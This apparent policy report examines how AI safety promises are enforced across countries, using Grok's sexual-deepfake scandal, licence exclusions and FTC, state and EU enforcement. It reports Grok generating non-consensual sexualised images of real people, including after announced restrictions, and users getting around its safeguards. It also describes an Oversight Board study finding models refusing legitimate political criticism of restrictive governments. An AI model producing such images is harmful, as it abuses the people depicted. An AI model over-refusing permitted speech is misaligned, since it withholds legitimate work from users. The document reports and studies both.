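On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. Two days later Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed the next day. Indonesian officials had found that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic images based on real photos of Indonesian residents (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Malaysia's regulator had already sent X and xAI notices demanding stronger safeguards. It called its block "preventive and proportionate" and said the block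 would stay until those safeguards were in place.

Other governments chose slower methods. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that India demanded a review of Grok's technology and governance, and that a Brazilian legislator called for its suspension.

X announced two restrictions on 14 January, both quoted by Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*:

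| | Editing photos | Generating images |
|---|---|---|
| What X said it stopped | Using the Grok account to edit images of real people into bikinis and other revealing clothing | Using the Grok account or Grok in X to generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing |
| Where | Everywhere, for all users | Only in jurisdictions where it is illegal |

X could probably have applied both restrictions country by country easily, but it did so with only one and restricted editing everywhere. A local ban on editing would have done little good, because the Grok account posts its pictures on a network that people read worldwide. A user in a country without a ban could have edited a photo of a woman in Jakarta to undress her, and her neighbours could have seen the result. Many governments had also protested about edited photos at the same time.

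The same weakness affects the rule on generating images. Geoblocking depends on where the user is, not on where the person in the picture lives. If Indonesia outlaws such images, a user in a country with no such law can still make them of an Indonesian singer. X also didn't name the jurisdictions, so a woman in Nairobi couldn't find out whether Kenya was among them. The Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026) reported that the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre called the move "not enough".

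### What later tests of Grok found

The restrictions left large gaps even where they applied. The morning after the announcement, the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and through Grok's website and app. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* that a free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The app and website still made sexual content in private.

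Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tested Grok with fully clothed photos of themselves and each other. They asked it to put the people in sexual or humiliating poses, often adding that the person hadn't consented. In mid-January Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the person was especially vulnerable. In late January it complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%), according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*.

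ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so xAI didn't have to choose between a useful image tool and a safe one. The test was small and covered only two countries, so it can't show whether Grok behaved better in Indonesia. The reporters also didn't ask for full nudity. But the results are strong evidence that X's announcement was much more accurate about its public account than about Grok.

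Malaysia restored access to Grok in late January, after the government confirmed that the company had added safeguards, Marketing-Interactive reported. Indonesia ended its three-week suspension on 1 February, after X promised in writing to comply with Indonesian law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia*. Officials said they would test X's claims and suspend the service again if they found violations. The Philippines also lifted its temporary ban, according to Business Today's *Indonesia restores access to Elon Musk's Grok under conditional approval* (2026).

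Indonesia thus got a promise that wasn't in any voluntary commitment. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments, but they didn't cover images like these. The promise was about Indonesian law, so it didn't help users in countries that hadn't blocked Grok.

The problem continued elsewhere. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. In November, two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

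### Models that refuse to criticise repressive governments

A single standard can also spread restrictions that most people in free countries would reject. The Oversight Board tested whether models are less willing to criticise governments that punish criticism. In March 2026 it gave seven kinds of request to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a government, and two were to justify or satirise violence.

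The researchers compared five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US. For each place, they asked about four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. They made 14,000 requests in total and got 13,524 usable responses. They wrote all the requests in English, sent them from Australia and turned off the cloud providers' extra filters, so the results reflect the models themselves. They counted a flyer that praised its target as a refusal.

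| Request | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Content justifying or satirising violence | 94% | 92% |

Refusal rates differed significantly only for requests for criticism. After the researchers controlled for model, place and target, the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The confidence interval ran from 2.75 to 27.1, so the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

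Individual models differed widely from the average. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests to criticize governments in permissive places and 59% of those about governments in restrictive ones. It made a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts but never made one against Xi Jinping. Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests. A model that readily produces political criticism may thus also have the weakest safeguards for women's photographs.

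The models' opinions differed too, even though they refused equally often. They were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, where 57% of the responses advising against it mentioned risk, compared with 12% in permissive places. Such advice can be sensible for someone in Riyadh but is much less useful to someone planning a legal demonstration in Brisbane, the board's own example.

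The board doesn't claim to know the cause. Training data may contain less criticism of these governments, or more warnings about it. General safety training may have made models cautious about political danger, or companies may have added deliberate restrictions. Some models cited local law, as when Gemini 3 Pro declined to violate Thailand's "lèse-majesté laws", but a model's account of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence. Taiwan also complicates a purely legal explanation, because it protects free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, perhaps because models treat anything about its relations with China as sensitive.

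The board didn't test chatbot apps, other languages or users inside the restrictive countries, so the results may not apply to them. They also may not apply to the newer models companies have released since March. Still, the gap appeared in models from several companies, so it is unlikely to be an accident in one product.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought China would struggle to spread its rules through companies' products, because companies often already make separate versions for the Chinese market. The board's results suggest that restrictive speech norms could spread without any company deciding to follow them abroad. If a model learns caution about Xi Jinping in training, users in Chile get that caution along with the model's refusals about nerve agents, and it is difficult to remove the caution for those users alone.

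For speech, varying the product by country can therefore be the better choice. The board points out that social media companies have sometimes complied with a country's restrictive law by blocking a post only there, leaving it visible elsewhere. It wants AI companies to publish how they respond to government demands and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer. A user in Santiago could then at least see that a Thai restriction was behind the answer and try another model.

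### Licences that leave out whole regions

Developers that publish a model's weights can exclude a country only through the licence, because they can't geoblock the copies people download. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, don't grant rights to people who live in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. Tencent, a Chinese developer, excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from its licence for HunyuanVideo, a video model released in December 2024. The licence also forbids using the model's output in those places.

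These exclusions are the opposite of the Brussels effect, in which a company follows a strict market's rules everywhere. Here the company leaves the strict market and offers the model to everyone else. It gives up little revenue, because a free download earns little in Europe, and it can avoid the EU's duties for models. People in Indonesia may use the model, but they can't count on a European risk assessment having made it safer.

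Meta's exclusion doesn't apply to people who use a finished product built on Llama 4. A company in São Paulo can build a chatbot on the model and offer it in Paris, although a Parisian company may not build the same chatbot. This suggests that the licence mainly limits Meta's legal exposure, since people in Europe can still use the model through someone else's product.

A worldwide licence can include usage rules. xAI lets anyone use the downloadable Grok 2 for research, but companies may use it commercially only if they follow xAI's acceptable use policy. xAI can revoke the licence if a company breaks the rules.

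Suppose a firm in Manila runs Grok 2 on its own servers to write messages for an investment scam. To enforce the licence, xAI would have to:

1. find out about the scam without seeing any of the firm's requests;
2. show that the messages came from Grok 2 and not from one of many similar models;
3. identify the people behind the firm;
4. persuade a court with power over them to act.

Even if xAI won, the firm's copy and any copies it had passed on would still work. The victims would probably have no right to enforce the licence themselves, because it is a contract with xAI. A bank or a hospital that downloads the model will probably follow the rules because, unlike the scammers in Manila, it has lawyers who read the terms and a reputation to lose.

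## Who can act when a commitment is broken abroad

The voluntary commitments contain no penalties. Someone in Dhaka harmed by a broken commitment has to rely on other laws, such as consumer protection law, and usually on a foreign authority choosing to enforce them.

### How well companies have kept their promises

Nobody knows how often companies break their commitments abroad, because the main studies of compliance don't measure conduct by country. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company independently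 and agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13.3%. Eleven companies scored zero on their commitment to keep model weights secure.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word, because the company may do the work without publishing anything about it. Some high scores are also too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models still got full marks for promising to label such content.

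None of the 30 indicators depends on where users live or which languages they speak. Wang and colleagues gave the point for sharing information with governments only to OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Sharing no information with Brazil or Kenya did not lower either company's score.

The clearest known breach of the Seoul commitments is the failure of some signatories to publish safety frameworks by February 2025, as they had promised. This breach affects every country equally. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai, had still not published one that November. No authority could penalise them.

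Even a published framework can be hard to enforce. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria and gave them low scores. Many commitments were so vague that the researchers couldn't tell whether a company had kept them, and a regulator or court would have the same problem.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

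The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can't enforce the Seoul commitments directly. But US law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and mattered to their choices.

Suppose a Californian developer says it monitors every account for weapons-related misuse but monitors only those in North America and Europe, and a firm in Dhaka picks that developer because of the statement. The case would be fairly strong because the claim is specific and false. A promise to consider outside test results "as appropriate" would be much harder to prove false.

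The SAFE WEB Act of 2006 makes clear that the FTC can act for customers in Dhaka. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018) applies the ban on deception to foreign commerce if the practice is likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involves "material conduct" there. A developer that wrote the claim and ran the monitoring in San Francisco would probably meet the second condition, even if it misled no Americans. The remedies include restitution to "domestic or foreign victims".

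Before that law, foreign customers had a weaker position. In *Branch v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), the Seventh Circuit upheld an FTC order against a man in Chicago who sold correspondence courses in Latin America, but on the grounds that the order protected his American competitors, not his students.

The FTC has also enforced voluntary promises made for the benefit of foreigners. US companies can voluntarily certify that they follow certain privacy rules when they receive personal data from Europe, and the FTC treats a false certification as deception. In 2009 it sued a Californian retailer that had made a false claim of this kind and led British shoppers to think they were buying from a British company. An AI developer's false claim about safeguards abroad would be similar.

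The FTC has brought cases over claims about AI products, including one in 2024 against Evolv, which had exaggerated how well its scanners detect weapons. It is now investigating AI developers' safety practices. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the investigation began a day after companies signed the White House Accord. *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation on 30 September.

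In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy and marketing, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Less than two weeks later it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

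Brinsa (2026) argues in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* that the investigation could turn voluntary safety statements into evidence. The request for marketing materials makes this plausible, because the FTC could compare what the companies told customers with what they did. But neither of Curi's reports mentions customers abroad, and an investigation may end without a case.

Someone in Dhaka can complain to the FTC but can't make it act. A first deception case usually ends in an order to stop, and the company risks fines only if it breaks the order. Refunds have been harder to get since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled out the FTC's quickest way to obtain them. The FTC (2023) asked Congress to restore that power and to make the SAFE WEB Act permanent, because the act expires on 30 September 2027.

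The FTC may also have other priorities. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports on a proposed policy under which companies risk deceiving consumers if they alter their models' answers to comply with state AI laws. In 2025 the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, similarly warned large technology companies against censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws. The FTC might therefore object if a developer met a host country's demand by changing its model for everyone.

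A host country's consumer agency may get more from the FTC by asking for help with its own investigation. By 2023 the FTC had issued more than 140 demands for evidence on behalf of 21 foreign agencies from only eight countries. When deciding whether to help, the FTC considers whether the agency would do the same for it. A regulator in Dhaka could ask for a developer's monitoring records this way, but the FTC could refuse.

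### Penalties under US state laws

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, depending on how serious it is. Violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not following the company's own safety framework. A developer that stopped monitoring accounts in South-East Asia, in breach of its framework, could therefore have to pay even if nobody in California was affected. The users of those accounts couldn't sue under SB 53 or claim a share of the penalty.

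Vague frameworks make such cases harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and argued that the group had misread an ambiguous passage.

New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for later ones. These are small amounts for the largest developers. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A public finding that it broke its own safety rules may worry the company more, especially if it is trying to attract investors or cautious business customers.

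### Virginia and Oregon against Grok's owners

States can also use ordinary consumer law, which covers harms far below SB 53's threshold. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the companies formerly known as xAI over Grok's sexualised images. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, the attorneys general argue that the companies avoided safeguards when designing and launching Grok.

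Virginia and Oregon both allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Virginia also accuses them of concealing risks, and Oregon argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Each wilful violation carries a penalty of up to $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. The total depends on what the courts count as a violation, and Oregon wants them to count every misleading statement separately. X's safety team replied that its rules ban such images, that users deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company has since tightened them.

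The suits claim nothing for women in Jakarta or Nairobi. In the Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, Jay Jones describes the case as justice for "the millions of Virginians" who have accounts on X. The City of Baltimore (2026) had already sued in March on behalf of its own residents. In January, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over possible breaches of California law, according to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*.

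Women abroad could still benefit if Virginia and Oregon win, because both states want court orders that would make the companies change their conduct. If the companies retrained Grok to refuse these requests, the change would help everyone. But they could instead add a filter only for users in those two states, much as X limited one of its earlier restrictions to places where the images were illegal. For someone in Nairobi, the wording of the orders would therefore matter more than the size of the penalties.

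### What the European Commission can punish

The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the AI Act's duties for AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. That turnover includes sales in countries such as Indonesia, but harm to people there may not be enough to trigger a fine.

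The European Commission can order a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk "at Union level". A disinformation campaign that did damage only in Nigeria would not meet that test. But the Commission can fine a company for giving false answers to its questions or refusing it access to a model. If a company lied when asked how a version sold only in Indonesia affected its risk assessment, the Commission could fine it without showing that anyone in Europe had been harmed.

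Someone in Dhaka who suspects a breach of the EU's AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The Act allows complaints from "any natural or legal person" and doesn't require them to live in the EU. For a chatbot whose maker also built the model, that authority is usually the AI Office, which doesn't have to open a case and can't award compensation.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Can conduct that affects only users abroad lead to a penalty? |
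|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Mainly if the company misleads the Commission about it |
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Yes, if it breaks the company's own framework |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Probably, if the model is also available in New York |
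| FTC Act | FTC | Usually nothing for a first offence; more than $50,000 per violation of an order | Yes, if material conduct takes place in the United States |
| Virginia and Oregon consumer laws | State attorneys general | $2,500 and $25,000 per wilful violation | Unclear |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Possibly, if the company breaches its duties in Korea |

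### Suing in the company's home country

Foreigners can sue an American company in American courts, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are doing. They first need a law that gives them a claim. The Seoul commitments aren't a contract with users, and only the FTC can enforce the FTC Act. Most claimants would have to argue that the company was negligent, that its product was defective or that it broke a state consumer law. California's unfair competition law can protect people outside the state if the misconduct happened in California, but they must have lost money or property, and someone who relied on a free chatbot may not have lost either.

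US federal laws often don't cover events abroad. The law firm Severson explains that courts presume these laws apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. If Congress hasn't, courts identify the conduct the law mainly addresses and ask where it took place.

In *Nieman v. Dryclean USA Franchise* (1999), a man sued to recover a $50,000 deposit he had paid a US company for a dry-cleaning franchise abroad. A lower court ordered a full refund, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed because the FTC rule he relied on didn't apply to foreign franchises. The SAFE WEB Act later confirmed the FTC's own power over foreign commerce but didn't give people like him a right to sue.

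American judges can also dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear, and they give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, they sent the victims' claims against Union Carbide to India. In a case about a chatbot, the records of the conversation, the tests and the decision to release the model would probably be in California. That would be a good reason to keep the case there, but the medical evidence and the witnesses might all be in Dhaka, which would favor a court in Bangladesh.

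Foreign victims sometimes overcome this obstacle. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, families from many countries sued in Chicago. Boeing accepted liability and agreed that foreign families could pursue compensation in Illinois. But investigators had established what went wrong with the aircraft, and the families had experienced lawyers. A death after one conversation with a chatbot would attract far less attention.

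Getting the evidence can require a separate lawsuit. Caio Machado, a research fellow at Harvard, says in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) that British Columbia obtained the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat records only by suing, after OpenAI had refused to share them. OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents. A family in Dhaka would have much less money for litigation. If they sued in Bangladesh, they could ask a US federal court to order the developer to hand over evidence for that case, but the judge could refuse.

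The rules differ somewhat for European developers. A French court can't turn away a case against the French company Mistral AI just because a Brazilian court would be more convenient. However, it would normally apply Brazilian law to an injury in Brazil, so the claimant would not gain the protection of French law.

### Auditors and boards under the White House Accord

Under the Accord, an outside auditor checks whether a company's safety controls work and reports to a committee of the company's board. The reported text does not exclude foreign deployments, but it does not require the auditor to examine them separately, so how much the audit helps people abroad will depend on what the auditor samples.

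An auditor who checks whether the company tested its model for help with biological weapons learns something relevant to every country that uses the model. When checking account monitoring, however, an auditor could look only at English conversations and conclude that it works. To find out whether it also works in Indonesia, the auditor would have to include Indonesian conversations and reviewers who can read them.

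Board members answer to the company and its shareholders, not to its users, but shareholders can sue them over harm abroad. Both 737 MAX crashes happened outside the United States, and Boeing's shareholders then sued its directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, not to the victims' families. An AI company's directors therefore have a financial reason to ask how its safeguards work in other countries, even though victims there can't force them to.

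### What a host country can do itself

A government can act fastest by blocking a service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did with Grok. But a block also cuts off people who use the service for work or study, and it doesn't affect copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Regulators can use existing privacy laws to target specific practices. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and threatened it with a fine of 50,000 reais a day. Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil. The authority lifted the ban in August, after Meta promised to notify users and make it easier for them to object.

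Consumer law can address unequal treatment of users in different countries. In 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection authority fined Meta $220 million over its handling of personal data, partly because Nigerians had less protection than people in countries with similar rules. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025, despite Meta's warning that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that monitored for abuse in Europe but not in Nigeria, although the case wasn't about AI safety.

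Courts in host countries may also agree to hear claims against foreign companies. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear a case accusing Meta of promoting posts that fuelled violence in Ethiopia. If claimants win damages in such a case, California's courts will often enforce the judgment. They generally won't enforce a foreign regulator's fine, so the regulator has to collect it from the company's local assets or rely on the company's wish to keep operating in the country.

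New AI laws can give regulators clearer powers. Viet Nam's law on AI, in force since March 2026, also covers foreign organisations that take part in AI activities there. But a law alone doesn't provide a regulator with money for a long lawsuit or staff who can test a model.

Procurement is often a more practical option for a small country. A health ministry could demand evidence that a model works in its patients' languages, notice of any dangerous error within three days, and a refund if the developer breaks these terms. It would need to prove only that the developer had broken the contract, not that anyone had been deceived. But the terms would cover only the service the ministry had bought, not the free chatbot its patients use at home.

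### When a small market is enough

Suppose a country's regulator requires safeguards that would cost a developer $8 million a year. A developer that earns $5 million there would save money by leaving, but one that earns $300 million will almost certainly comply. The same calculation applies to fines and blocks. Brazil and Nigeria could put pressure on Meta because each has so many users. Low-income countries account for so few ChatGPT visits that losing one would hardly affect OpenAI's revenue.

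Malaysia has about 35 million people and had signed neither of the Seoul declarations, but it got xAI to add safeguards within three weeks of blocking Grok. Canada, which has slightly more people and no AI law, got OpenAI to relax its criteria for referring users to the police.

Neither company had to give up much revenue to make these changes. Both had also received a lot of bad publicity, and several governments acted against Grok at once, so it is hard to tell how much Malaysia's block achieved by itself. A small country would have more trouble getting a company to do something expensive, such as full safety testing in a language that few paying customers speak.

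Changes that companies make under pressure can also be temporary. Machado points out in the CIVICUS Lens interview that OpenAI could change its criteria for police referrals again, and that no independent body can penalise it for doing so. A government can make a company's promise harder to abandon by getting it in writing, as Indonesia did with X, and by making market access depend on it.

Small countries can also act together. If ten countries that each bring in $5 million a year demanded the same safeguards, the developer from the earlier example would risk losing $50 million to avoid spending $8 million. The EU has influence partly because its 27 members act together, since most would be small markets on their own. A regional group could start with a shared test in its main languages and a common set of purchasing terms, neither of which requires a new treaty.
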